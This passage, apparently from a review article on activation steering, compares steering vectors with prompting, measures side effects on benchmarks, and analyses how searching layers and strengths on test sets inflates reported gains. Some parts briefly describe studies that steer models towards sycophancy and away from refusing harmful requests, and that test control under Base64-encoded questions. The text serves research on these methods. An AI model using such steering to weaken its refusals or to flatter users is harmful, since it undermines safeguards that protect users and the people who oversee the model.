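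The judge also makes mistakes. It gave a concept rating of 0 for ornithology to a reply that retold Walt Disney's life as that of a bird raised among finches and sparrows. In a small trial, Danish students rated some replies more generously than the judge did, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear sign that the judge favored one method.

### Why a prompt can act selectively

A prompt changes the model's computation through attention. At each new token, the model scores every earlier token by how well it matches, and takes in more information from those with higher scores. The weight on an earlier token is proportional to e raised to its score. Suppose a token in the instruction scores 5 at one point in the reply, while 20 other tokens score 0. The instruction token then receives 148/168, or 88%, of the weight. At another point, where all 21 tokens score 0, it receives 1/21, or 5%. A fixed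 steering vector, by contrast, adds the same amount at both points.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this difference. They took replies that a model had written under a steering prompt and ran the model on them again without the prompt. Subtracting the two sets of activations gives the change that the prompt causes at each token i. If the changes all point in one direction z, they can be written as

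Δᵢ = cᵢ z

Ordinary steering requires every cᵢ to be the same number. In Llama-3.2-3B, under a prompt for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the change was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Heyman and Vandeputte saw the same pattern for other traits and models.

Suppose a prompt causes a change of 10 at one token and 0 at the next nine. The constant steering strength that best fits these ten values is their average, 1, which is 9 too low at the first token and 1 too high at the other nine. Raising the strength to 10 matches the first token but disturbs the other nine ten times as much. No single strength can match all ten tokens. Some earlier methods adjust the strength at each token so that the vector is equally present everywhere, which makes steering even less like prompting.

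A steering strength that suits one question may also fail on the next. Researchers usually run a grid search and choose the strength whose outputs score highest, but *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) points out that even an exhaustive search can settle on a value that doesn't work for new prompts.

The other reason prompts do well is probably that developers train chat models to follow instructions, whereas a steering vector may change activations in ways that never occurred in training. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair baseline for this reason. The advantage still matters to someone who only wants the better result.

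### Vectors that behave more like prompts

Heyman and Vandeputte replace the single strength with one that the model's own activations determine:

h ← h + α λ(h) z, with λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

The weights w and the number b are trained along with the direction z. If w · h + b is −2 at one token and 3 at the next, the method leaves the first token's activation unchanged and adds 3αz to the second's. One version of the training pushes the steered activations to match those the prompt produces. Another only pushes them to make the prompted reply likely, which worked better for traits that a single direction describes poorly. Because training can leave out replies where the prompt failed, the vector could in principle do better than the prompt it imitates.

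They report that their method outperforms existing steering methods on three benchmarks and several model families, and that it compares "favorably to prompting" on AxBench and a test of personality traits. Their summary of results does not include a similar claim about prompting for the third benchmark.

Bao and colleagues still use a fixed vector, but they add it only to the first two and last two tokens of the user's prompt, not to the reply. The vector affects the reply only when later tokens attend to those four positions, which is also how a written instruction affects the reply.

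They also worked out how to train the strength and direction together. The change to the activation is z = αv, so one training step alters it by

Δz = Δα · v + α · Δv + Δα · Δv

As a model's activations get longer, each of these three terms has to stay at a moderate size, or either the strength or the direction stops changing during training and the other destabilizes the model. Bao and colleagues show that this requires keeping the product of the two learning rates constant, so a higher rate for the strength requires a lower one for the direction. For activations with n entries, they initialize the entries of the direction v at a size near 1/√n and the strength near √n. With 2,000 entries, the strength starts at about 45, compared with the fixed strength of 1 that failed in AxBench.

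The table shows overall AxBench scores for the best version of each approach. Bao and colleagues tested 500 concepts on the Gemma models and 100 on Qwen.

| Model | Prompting | Vector at every token | Vector on four prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.769 | 0.803 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.905 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 | 1.060 | 0.982 | 1.102 |

The prompt-only vector beat prompting on the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, and by 0.04 on the largest, but prompting stayed well ahead on Gemma-2-9B. The lead on Gemma-2-2B is uncertain because the prompting score comes from the original AxBench paper, and scores can change when a method is rerun. When Arad and colleagues reran AxBench's plain SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B, the score at layer 20 changed by 0.10, as much as that lead.

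These vectors also take more work than a prompt. Each concept needs 72 training replies from GPT-4o mini, and the best version also needs a matching set of replies without the concept. But when Bao and colleagues added text to the user's instruction telling the model to avoid the concept, vectors applied at every token held up best and prompting held up worst.

### Side effects on MMLU and GSM8K

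Bao and colleagues then measured how much steering towards a concept lowers accuracy on unrelated questions. They averaged over 50 concepts and used tinyMMLU and tinyGSM8K, small subsets meant to predict scores on the full benchmarks. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the best AxBench training method for both kinds of vector.

| Model | Benchmark | Unsteered | Prompting | Four prompt tokens | Every token |
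|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | tinyMMLU | 54.0 | 53.7 | 51.3 | 37.8 |
| | tinyGSM8K | 79.0 | 61.0 | 50.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | tinyMMLU | 74.0 | 62.1 | 56.2 | 41.3 |
| | tinyGSM8K | 93.0 | 88.6 | 66.8 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | tinyMMLU | 74.0 | 63.8 | 59.2 | 39.2 |
| | tinyGSM8K | 97.0 | 93.4 | 79.2 | 6.9 |

Adding the steering vector at every token left the model almost unable to solve word problems. Prompting also lowered scores, by up to 18 points, because the model had to do a second task, such as mentioning a bridge, while doing arithmetic. But prompting lowered scores the least in every row of the table.

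The damage is probably larger on GSM8K than on MMLU because GSM8K answers are longer. If a vector has a 2% chance of corrupting each token, a one-token answer has a 98% chance of being uncorrupted, but a 100-token solution has only a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰). The prompt-only vector does better because it isn't applied directly to the solution's tokens.

The drawback of the prompt-only vector is weaker steering on long inputs. The tinyGSM8K prompts average about 1,000 tokens, so the four altered tokens had less influence. On the overall steering score, the prompt-only vector fell to 0.39 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.70 for the vector applied at every token and 1.03 for prompting.

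Bao and colleagues measured these losses while steering models towards irrelevant topics, at strengths set in training to make the topic appear in the text. The results show how much ability a strong vector can destroy, but a vector built for reasoning would not cause the same losses. In several studies, vectors that encourage step-by-step working raised GSM8K scores.

### FaithSteer-BENCH

In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested older methods at weaker settings. They steered models towards or away from eight behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal, using two-option questions. For each method, they chose one strength on separate data and kept it for every later test. They measured accuracy on MMLU, RACE (reading comprehension), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and GLUE (language tasks such as judging whether one sentence implies another).

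The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the eight behaviors.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat, MMLU | Llama-2-7B-Chat, average of four | Llama-2-13B-Chat, MMLU | Llama-2-13B-Chat, average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | +0.1 | +0.1 | +2.4 | +0.8 |
| Principal component | −14.4 | −11.8 | +0.4 | −2.7 |
| Principal component, deeper layers | −14.0 | −11.6 | +0.5 | −2.6 |
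| Probe-based (ITI) | −5.3 | −5.0 | +1.4 | −1.7 |

The difference of means had almost no side effects, which agrees with the earlier check by Panickssery and colleagues. The other three methods clearly harmed the smaller model. Part of the difference may come from strength, because Ding and colleagues added the difference of means at a strength of 1 and the other vectors at 20. They chose each strength for its effect on behavior without limiting the loss of ability. They also added every vector to the residual stream at one layer, so the ITI row doesn't test the original method, which shifts selected attention heads and had slightly raised LLaMA-7B's MMLU score.

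All four benchmarks have short answers, and the results from Bao and colleagues suggest that much of the damage from steering doesn't show up in short answers. A vector that leaves MMLU scores unchanged could still disrupt a long chain of thought.

Ding and colleagues apply three pass-or-fail gates to their measurements. A method has to control the behavior, reduce general ability by no more than 2 points, and keep at least 80% of its control when they alter the questions, for instance by encoding them in Base64, which writes text as a string of letters and digits. For refusal, they tested the difference of means and ITI on four models, and none of the eight combinations passed the first gate. The difference of means passed the second gate on all four models, while ITI passed it on none.

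The third gate is harder to interpret because it compares a steered model with itself rather than with an unsteered one. Under Base64, most scores fell to about 50%, the chance level for two options, which may only mean that the models couldn't read the encoded questions. The one combination that passed, the difference of means on Gemma-7B, also fell, to 48%. It kept 83% of its control score only because that score was just 58%.

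FaithSteer-BENCH has no prompting baseline, so it can't show whether an instruction would have controlled the same behaviors with smaller side effects. Bao and colleagues did include one, and prompting had smaller side effects than either kind of vector on all three models.

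## How the choice of layer, strength and token position can inflate gains

Studies that report higher benchmark scores are often less strict than Ding and colleagues about choosing their settings on separate data. Nobody can predict which layer, strength and token position will suit a model, so researchers try many combinations and keep the best. If they compare them on the same questions that supply the final score, they choose the winner partly for its luck, and part of the reported gain is noise. Of five studies that steered models towards truthfulness or better reasoning, only COMPASS clearly chose both its layers and its strength on questions that did not count towards its final score.

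### Why steering has more settings than a prompt

Trying eight strengths at each layer of a 32-layer model gives 256 ways to add a steering vector. A researcher can also add the vector at every generated token, only at the end of the prompt or only at paragraph breaks, which brings the total to 768. Some methods also require choosing how many attention heads or neurons to steer, or which SAE features to use.

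Strength values can't be transferred directly between methods because each uses its own unit. Li and colleagues used a strength of 15 for ITI, measured in standard deviations of an attention head's output. Højer and colleagues scaled their vectors by the typical length of the model's activations and used a strength of −2.6 on GSM8K. Dong and colleagues used strengths of 0.1 to 0.3 times the difference between a neuron's average activation in right and wrong solutions.

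Even within one method, the same strength can mean different things at different layers. Dutta and colleagues therefore compared ranges of layers at the same total dose:

D = α Σ ‖δᵢ‖

Here δᵢ is the vector that head i adds to the residual stream per unit of strength α. If the selected heads in one range of layers add vectors with a total length of 0.5 per unit, and those in another range add 1, then strengths of 16 and 8 respectively both give a dose of 8. Unless α is adjusted this way, differences in score between layers can partly reflect differences in dose.

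A prompt can also be worded in many ways, and choosing the best of 256 wordings on the test questions would inflate its score as much as the same search inflates a steered score. Steering papers usually report only one or two prompts, so they compare the best of many steered scores with one or two prompted scores.

### How far the best of 256 useless settings rises above the truth

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% and none of 256 steering settings changes it. Each measured score will still differ from 50% by chance, typically by about one standard error. Any given setting has about a 1 in 390 chance of scoring at least 2.8 standard errors too high. If the errors are independent, there is a roughly even chance that at least one of the 256 settings does so, and the highest score is on average about 2.8 standard errors above the true accuracy.

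On the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, one standard error is about 1.4 points, so the best of the settings that have no real effect would show an apparent gain of about 4 points. On 50 questions, one standard error is about 7 points and the apparent gain would be about 20. The model would answer 35 of the 50 questions correctly, although its expected score is 25.

Real settings are not independent. All of them face the same questions, neighboring layers and strengths produce similar answers, and a very weak vector leaves most answers unchanged. If the errors of any two settings have correlation ρ, each error splits into a part that all settings share and a part of its own. Only the second part differs between settings, so it is the only part that picking the best can exploit. Its typical size is √(1 − ρ) standard errors, which gives

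expected excess ≈ 2.8 × √(1 − ρ) standard errors

The table shows the expected excess in percentage points for a model with a true accuracy of 50%. The first three rows, which assume independent errors, are upper limits.

| Settings tried | Correlation of errors | Standard errors above the truth | 1,319 questions | 500 questions | 50 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 8.2 |
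| 20 | 0 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 13.2 |
| 256 | 0 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 19.8 |
| 256 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 14.0 |
| 256 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 6.3 |

Trying fewer settings reduces the inflation slowly, and going from 256 settings to 20 removes only about a third of it. Using more questions helps more reliably, since four times as many questions halve the inflation.

If the settings have real effects, a search finds some of them, and the measured gain usually exceeds the true gain by less than in the table. For example, Da Silva and colleagues' function vectors did much better after a full search than at default settings, but a search on the scored questions can't show how much of that improvement is luck.

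### What five studies did

The table records how each study chose its settings. "Not stated" means that the paper doesn't give the information.

| Study | Settings tried | Questions used to choose them | Scored on the same questions? | Equal search for prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (ITI) | Numbers of heads and strengths; count not stated | 81 TruthfulQA questions | Not stated | Not stated; one kind of few-shot prompt |
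| Højer and colleagues | 21 strengths for Pythia and about 61 for Mistral, at one layer | The test set | Yes | Not stated |
| Li, Wang and colleagues (SAE features) | Several features, with strengths up to about 0.5; count not stated | 300 GSM8K questions; not stated for other benchmarks | Yes for GSM8K; otherwise not stated | Not stated |
| Dutta and colleagues (COMPASS) | Several ranges of late layers, each at 4 or 5 strengths | 300 separate questions per benchmark | No | No; one direct prompt and one chain-of-thought prompt per benchmark |
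| Dong and colleagues (AdaRAS) | Strengths from 0.1 to 0.3; count not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No; two wordings and one prompt with worked examples |

Choosing the best settings can't explain the largest gains. Dutta and colleagues built their vectors on a fitting set of 400 to 1,600 questions, chose layers and strength using 300 others, and then ran the test set once. The winning setting's score on the 300 questions is probably too high, but this doesn't inflate its test score. Their 16.9-point gain for Llama on GSM8K is more than four times what the best of 256 useless settings would typically show. They don't explain why they steer eight heads, but steering a single head already raised Llama's score from 65.0% to 75.1%, so that choice can account for only part of the gain.

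The COMPASS paper's comparison with rival steering methods may even put COMPASS at a disadvantage. The paper reports ITI and another method at whichever strength gave the best accuracy, and it doesn't mention using separate questions to find that strength.

The choice of settings could have inflated ITI's gains only slightly. Li and colleagues built trial vectors from about 41 questions and compared settings on about as many. They then scored the whole benchmark by cross-validation, and they don't mention leaving those questions out. But the questions used to compare settings make up only 5% of TruthfulQA, so a lucky 20-point gain on them would raise the full benchmark score by 1 point, whereas ITI raised Alpaca's score by 32.6 points.

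Their comparison of directions also measures this kind of luck fairly directly, because they searched for the random direction's best strength too, and it still gained only 0.7 points. Dutta and colleagues tested their random direction only at the strength they had chosen for the real one, so their control doesn't show how much the random direction could have gained at its own best strength.

Gains of a few points are harder to trust. Højer and colleagues plotted accuracy against strength on the test set and discussed the model's behavior at the best value. They tested on 400 of the 2,000 examples in bAbI, a puzzle benchmark. If none of the 61 strengths had any effect and their errors were independent, the best one would still score almost 6 points too high by chance.

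Errors at neighboring strengths should be strongly correlated, which would make the curve smooth and the excess much smaller. But the GSM8K curve is jagged, as Højer and colleagues point out, which suggests that small changes in strength change many answers. A peak that covers several neighboring strengths would be more convincing than a single spike. Højer and colleagues published the whole curve, so readers can see the problem.

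Li, Wang and colleagues list six suitable features for the thinking model and report a gain of 3.0 points. If they tried each feature at five strengths on the same 300 GSM8K questions they used for the final score, the best of the 30 settings could score up to 4.5 points too high by chance.

They checked the sample by running the unsteered models on all of GSM8K. Three models scored within half a point of their sample scores, but Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.7% on the full set and 60.3% on the sample. That 5.6-point difference is more than twice the 2.3 points that steering added to Llama's score. The sample may have been representative for most of the models, but it was not for Llama, and they didn't run the steered models on the full set.

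The AdaRAS gains on AIME are the most vulnerable to selection bias, because Dong and colleagues scored only 23 questions from 2024 and 22 from 2025. They don't state which questions they used to search for the strength. In a separate sweep on AIME, accuracy peaked at a strength of 0.3 for 2024 and 0.4 for 2025, and about 50 neurons worked best, the number used in all their main experiments. Suppose they had tried only three strengths, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and none had any effect. If the errors were independent, the best would still score about 9 points too high on 23 questions, which is two extra problems compared with the reported gain of three.

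The classifier that decides when AdaRAS should steer was trained on 828 labeled examples from a separate AIME training set, which could also have been used to choose the steering strength.

Trying just two prompts on the unsteered model would shrink one of the AIME gains. That model did better with the phrase "Let's think step by step" on AIME 2024 and better without it on AIME 2025. If we use its better score on each test, just as the steered model's score may come from the best of several strengths, the gain on AIME 2025 falls from 13.6 points to 4.5, or one test problem.

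### Vectors vary with the prompts and examples behind them

Researchers also choose how to build the vector, and different choices can produce very different vectors. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested seven ways of writing the prompts for a difference-of-means vector. The prompts differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and five worked examples. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's personality and attitudes. They built each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others, using the same layer throughout.

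Vectors for the same behavior, made from seven kinds of prompt, had pairwise cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so some pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet all seven kinds moved the model in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly best. Trying all seven on the scored questions would therefore offer little real improvement and seven more chances of a high score by luck. Because the vectors point in such different directions, their errors are probably less correlated than the errors at neighboring strengths.

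The number of examples used to compute a steering vector also matters. Vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied so much between random draws that the variation hid any difference between kinds of prompt. Vectors from 200 to 500 examples were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

A simple model shows why. Suppose the differences in activation within each pair scatter around their true mean μ, and s² is the average squared distance from it. An average over N pairs still misses μ by a squared distance of about s²/N. Two vectors from separate samples then have a cosine similarity of about

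1 / (1 + s² / (N‖μ‖²))

If s² is twice ‖μ‖², the similarity is 0.71 for 5 pairs, 0.94 for 30 and 0.99 for 200. The experiment draws all its samples from the same 1,000 examples, so large samples also overlap, which makes the vectors look somewhat more stable than they would with fresh data.

Reasoning studies differ widely in how much data they use. Dutta and colleagues used 800 right and 800 wrong answers for GSM8K. Dong and colleagues identified their neurons from about 15 questions per benchmark, with four pairs of right and wrong solutions for each question. Those 60 pairs contain less independent information than pairs from 60 different questions would, so another set of 15 questions might have given different neurons.

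Li and colleagues found that truthfulness stopped improving after relatively few training questions. When they repeated the ITI experiment five times, its true-times-informative score had a standard deviation of about 5 points across runs. (Their table labels the figures as percentages, but they only make sense as fractions.) They call the results quite stable, but that standard deviation is more than a third of the 11.8-point gain from steering with the difference of means. Reporting only the best run would be another form of selection.

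A vector that works on average can also push individual answers the wrong way. Braun and colleagues measured the model's preference as

m = score of the answer that shows the behavior − score of the other answer

Steering moved m in the wrong direction, for example from 1.0 to 0.4, on about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior. These figures don't translate directly into lost accuracy, because such a shift may not change the model's answer and the questions have no factually correct answer.

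Some steering results may be noisy because the vector breaks many correct answers while fixing others. Its net gain then has a larger standard error than the same gain from a vector that changes few answers, so a search over layers, strengths and token positions can inflate the measured gain more.

Two measurements on the training examples predicted which behaviors a vector could steer. The first is how closely the difference within each pair aligns with the vector. The second is how well the vector separates the two groups of activations, calculated as the gap between their averages divided by their standard deviation. If the averages are +1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a separation of 4, while a standard deviation of 2 gives a separation of 1, and the groups overlap heavily. Braun (2025) argues in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer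 thesis on the same experiments, that a single direction is too simple to represent many behaviors. Both studies used one model and two-option questions, and nobody has shown that the same measurements predict gains in mathematics.

### A protocol that avoids selection on the test set

The following procedure keeps luck in the search from reaching the final score. COMPASS already follows much of it.

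1. **Split the questions three ways before building anything.** Use one set to build the vector, a second to choose the settings and a third for the final score. Venhoff and colleagues made a similar separation when they chose among their sets of vectors on a mix of questions separate from the benchmarks.
2. **Check that the vector is stable.** Build it twice from separate halves of the first set. If the two versions point in clearly different directions, collect more examples.
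3. **List the settings in advance and report how many there are.** Compare layers at equal doses, so that a layer doesn't win only because its vectors are longer.
4. **Choose on the second set only.** With 300 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 2.9 points, so a lead of a point or two between settings means little. A strength whose neighbors also do well is a safer choice than an isolated peak.
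5. **Give the alternatives the same number of tries.** If the steering search covers 20 settings, try 20 prompts on the same 300 questions, including prompts with worked examples. Put a random vector through the same search as well, to measure what any disturbance of the model can achieve.
6. **Run each method's chosen setting once on the third set.** Report how many answers steering corrected and how many it broke, and repeat the whole procedure with a vector built from a new sample.

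For a benchmark as small as AIME, questions from older exams can fill the first two sets. Where no such questions exist, researchers can divide the benchmark into parts, choose the settings on all but one part, score the remaining part, and repeat until every part has been scored. ITI cross-validated the vectors and the choice of attention heads this way, but not the number of heads or the steering strength.

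Choosing the setting on separate questions also requires fewer model answers than searching on the test set. Testing 256 settings on the full GSM8K test set takes about 338,000 answers. Testing them on 300 separate questions and then running only the best one on the test set takes about 78,000.

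## How results vary with model size and post-training

Most steering experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In comparisons within one model family, vectors have usually worked about as well or better on the larger models. Prompting tends to improve faster with size, though, so steering's advantage over a good prompt often shrinks. The effects of post-training are less consistent and depend on the kind of vector.

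A smaller gain on a larger or more heavily trained model could mean that an ordinary prompt already brings out its ability, or that post-training has already made the change the vector would make. The layer and strength that worked on one model may also be wrong for another, in which case the smaller gain would reflect poor tuning rather than a limit of steering.

### Comparisons within one model family

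The cleanest size comparison uses Pythia, a family of base models trained on the same data. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tests five of them, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on 23 concepts that each have a one-token target. As size increased, the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9, and the average increase in the target's probability grew about 3.4-fold. Both stopped growing between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The count of steerable concepts is an indirect measure, based on whether a predictive score passes a threshold, but that score correlated at 0.86 or higher with the measured effect of steering.

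The Llama 2 base models, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens each, extend the range to 70 billion parameters. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors gave largely consistent results across the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions on their six main tasks, and worked best in the early to middle layers at every size.

However, they used more attention heads as model size increased, going from 20 to 50 to 100. The most influential single head raised the probability of the right answer by about 0.047 on average in the smallest model and 0.037 in the largest, so the larger model seems to spread the task over more heads. Using only the 10 heads that were enough for GPT-J might have produced a weaker vector on the largest model, which could have been mistaken for an effect of size.

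Their two-step list tasks, such as giving the capital of the last country in a list, show a larger difference. Averaged over eight tasks, function vectors extracted from ten-shot prompts scored 49% on the 13-billion-parameter model and 62% on the 70-billion-parameter one, while the prompts themselves scored 78% and 80%. About two-thirds of the vectors' improvement came from one task, giving the past tense of the last verb, where accuracy rose from 22% to 93%. Vectors made by adding and subtracting simpler function vectors improved from 45% to 65%, but they didn't beat the ten-shot prompt more often on larger models. They beat it on three of the eight tasks with GPT-J, two with the 13-billion-parameter model, and two with the 70-billion-parameter model, one of those by a single point.

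In the 36-model rerun, Da Silva and colleagues found that task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. These models come from different families, so they differ in training as well as size.

Steering results can differ greatly between model families. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares function vectors with other directions of the same length in one Llama and one Qwen model. In Llama, the vector for the target task had a normalized effect of 0.82, while the four comparison directions had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the target vector had an effect of 0.54, three comparison directions had effects of 0.61 to 0.67, and a random direction had an effect of 0.18. Comparing a small Llama with a large Qwen could therefore make a family difference look like a size difference.

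One study found that steering weakens with size. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the chat versions of Llama 2 towards and away from refusing harmful requests, using a difference of means. They summarized the peak effect y at x billion parameters as

y = 0.081 + 2.4 e^(−0.42x)

The formula gives about 0.21 at 7 billion parameters, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion. But it has three adjustable numbers and the study has only three models, so it would fit almost any decline that levels off. Ali and colleagues tried every layer but not a range of steering strengths, and they suggest testing larger vectors on larger models in future work. The best layer stayed at about 40% of the model's depth, so a suitable layer may be easier to predict from model size than a suitable strength.

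### Prompts gain more from scale

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) compared steering with prompting on summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. They tested 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. For each property they wanted to control, such as sentiment, topic or readability, they built a difference-of-means vector from 100 contrasting pairs of texts. The prompts asked for the property directly, for example by telling the model to emphasize optimistic viewpoints.

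Steering controlled news summaries more strongly than prompting in small models and about equally in large ones. Both methods worked better as models grew, but prompting improved more. On the smallest Llama model, summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt for positive sentiment. Steering gave 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2, so it beat prompting only at the higher strength. Above 2, all the models began to repeat themselves and invent facts.

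Larger models tolerated strong steering better, which Braun and colleagues attribute to the models' additional layers. Similarly, Ding and colleagues found that their principal-component vectors damaged general ability much more in Llama-2-7B-Chat than in the 13-billion-parameter version.

The summarization study measured control over text rather than correct answers, and it used middle-to-late layers without searching for the best one. Its Llama models also differ in training as well as size, because Meta distilled the two smallest from larger models. But results from AxBench and GSM8K show a similar pattern in two of three families. On AxBench, Bao and colleagues' vector beat prompting on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model but lost to it on the 9-billion-parameter one. When He and colleagues added SAE steering to a chain-of-thought prompt, GSM8K accuracy rose by 4.7 points on the 4-billion-parameter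 Gemma 3 model but by only 0.1 on the 12-billion-parameter one. On Qwen3, the same addition lowered accuracy by 0.1 points with 0.6 billion parameters and raised it by 1.4 with 4 billion.

The Gemma-3 results are the best evidence that larger models have less left for steering to elicit. The vector removed about a fifth of the smaller model's errors and about 1% of the larger model's, so the larger model's smaller gain isn't just a result of starting closer to 100%. In Qwen3, the score with prompting barely changed with size, and the gain from steering didn't shrink. The quality of the prompted answers may therefore matter more than the number of parameters, but six models are too few to be sure.

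### Base models and their post-trained versions

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version holds size and architecture fixed. In the 36-model rerun, post-trained models on average did better than their base versions with function vectors, especially where the base model did badly, but worse with task vectors. Their advantage with function vectors grew when the vectors included more attention heads. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may spread access to information across more of the model. A task vector replaces the activation instead of adding to it, so it may destroy information that post-trained models keep at that position, though this is only a guess.

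Davidson and colleagues compared four versions of OLMo-2-7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example responses, one trained further on human preferences, and a final one trained with reinforcement learning. Function vectors made from written instructions worked better after fine-tuning and better again after preference training, but reinforcement learning made little difference.

Post-training also changed the depth of the useful heads. In base models, the heads found only with instructions were several layers deeper than those found only with worked examples, but in post-trained models the two groups were at almost the same depth. The best layer can therefore differ between two versions of the same model. When Davidson and colleagues used the best layer for each model instead of a fixed one, scores rose but the overall pattern stayed the same. A poor choice of layer may explain the failure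 on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but not the general advantage of post-trained models.

Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning, and their mathematics results help to test whether post-training has already made the change that steering would make. With these vectors, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly higher on GSM8K than the unsteered instruction-tuned version but about 10 points lower on MATH, so the vectors could replace post-training only on GSM8K, the easier benchmark. The instruction-tuned model also gained about 20 points on each benchmark from its own vectors, so instruction tuning hadn't produced all the improvement that vectors could. In the follow-up study, however, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B gained very little, so the overlap between post-training and steering evidently depends on the model.

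Truthfulness results are just as mixed. ITI helped Alpaca far more than its base model, LLaMA-7B, but in *REAL* it did worse on the post-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B than on their base versions.

Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, tested fine-tuning and steering on TruthfulQA, both separately and together. One version of their method builds a steering vector from questions that the model got wrong, subtracting the average activation for the model's answers from the average for the correct ones. If the model answers that the capital of France is London, for example, the vector points from "London" towards "Paris". They chose the layer and strength on a separate fifth of the questions and measured accuracy on another fifth, which protects the results from selection bias. Steering alone raised accuracy by 22 points on average, and fine-tuning alone raised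 it by 9. Steering the fine-tuned model added another 27 points, but the vectors for TruthfulQA substantially lowered MMLU accuracy.

The same method did much less for knowledge and reasoning. Cui and Chen tested it on OpenBookQA, ARC Challenge (school science questions) and questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Steering improved all three scores for a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the paper gives both sizes). The gains were negligible or inconsistent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Nous-Hermes-2, a fine-tuned version of Mistral. Li, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when steering with SAE features. Their R1-distilled Llama gained 3.2 points on average and Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.8, so training a model to reason doesn't always remove the benefit of steering.

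### A direction that failed on a reasoning-distilled model

A steering vector can lose its effect even between models with the same architecture. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* (ICML 2026), Liu and Sreedhar steered models towards and away from common reasoning errors. They wrote 470 test items covering 11 kinds of bias. One is base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something is. For example, someone told that a man is shy and loves books might guess that he is a librarian, although there are far more farmers than librarians. Liu and Sreedhar call the tempting wrong answer, here "librarian", the lure.

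They trained a linear probe to recognize the bias from activations before the model starts its answer, then added the probe's direction throughout the answer. They steered on the three categories where the models were most vulnerable. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the lure rate rose steadily from 31% at a strength of +5 to 69% at −5. None of the outputs became incoherent.

The same procedure barely affected R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek's distilled model. Steering at each of four layers, including the one where the probe worked best, moved the lure rate up or down by no more than 5 points, and the changes didn't follow the steering strength. A probe could still read the bias from the model's activations, but adding the direction didn't control the answer.

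Steering failed on the distilled model even though it had room to move the rate of lure choices in either direction. The model chose the lure on 25.5% of all items, compared with 33.2% for Llama. The choice of layer seems unlikely to be the whole problem, since steering failed at four layers. The strength may have been wrong, because Liu and Sreedhar didn't rescale the vector for the distilled model. An additional test near the final answer may have been too weak to show an effect, because the intervention barely changed the model's predictions at the end of the prompt.

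The model's long chain of thought may also matter. Liu and Sreedhar found that a linear direction separated biased from unbiased cases better at some points in the chain than at others. If the relevant direction turned by 80 degrees, only about 17% of a fixed shift would still act along it (cos 80° ≈ 0.17). Liu and Sreedhar limit their conclusion to this kind of fixed vector and don't rule out interventions that vary the strength, use several layers or amplify SAE features.

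They also found that among models not trained to reason, a larger one isn't always less biased. The instruction-tuned OLMo-3 chose the lure on 14.9% of items at 7 billion parameters and 19.6% at 32 billion, while the 32-billion-parameter thinking version chose it on 0.4%. Reasoning training nearly eliminated the error in that family, so a steering vector would have almost none of it left to correct. But a model that avoids the lure can still give a different wrong answer.

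### The largest models tested

The largest model in the published accuracy tests appears to be a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, which Vitenko steered to shorten its reasoning. Steering lowered accuracy on competition problems at all four model sizes in that experiment, and the loss didn't steadily grow or shrink as the models got larger.

The largest models that researchers have steered to raise accuracy have 70 billion parameters. They include Llama-2-70B in the function-vector experiments and Llama-3.3-70B in the GSM8K experiments of He and colleagues. There appear to be no published tests on a larger model or on a leading proprietary model of 2026. Only the developers could run such tests on proprietary models, because outside researchers don't have access to the activations.

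Many recent steering studies still use much smaller models. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), which aims to reduce the search for layers and strengths, uses three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) covers two common open models and leaves open whether its findings apply to much larger ones. Extending the size trends from 70 billion parameters to frontier models would be risky, because frontier models are also trained differently, and post-training alone can change both the size of a steering effect and the settings that produce it.

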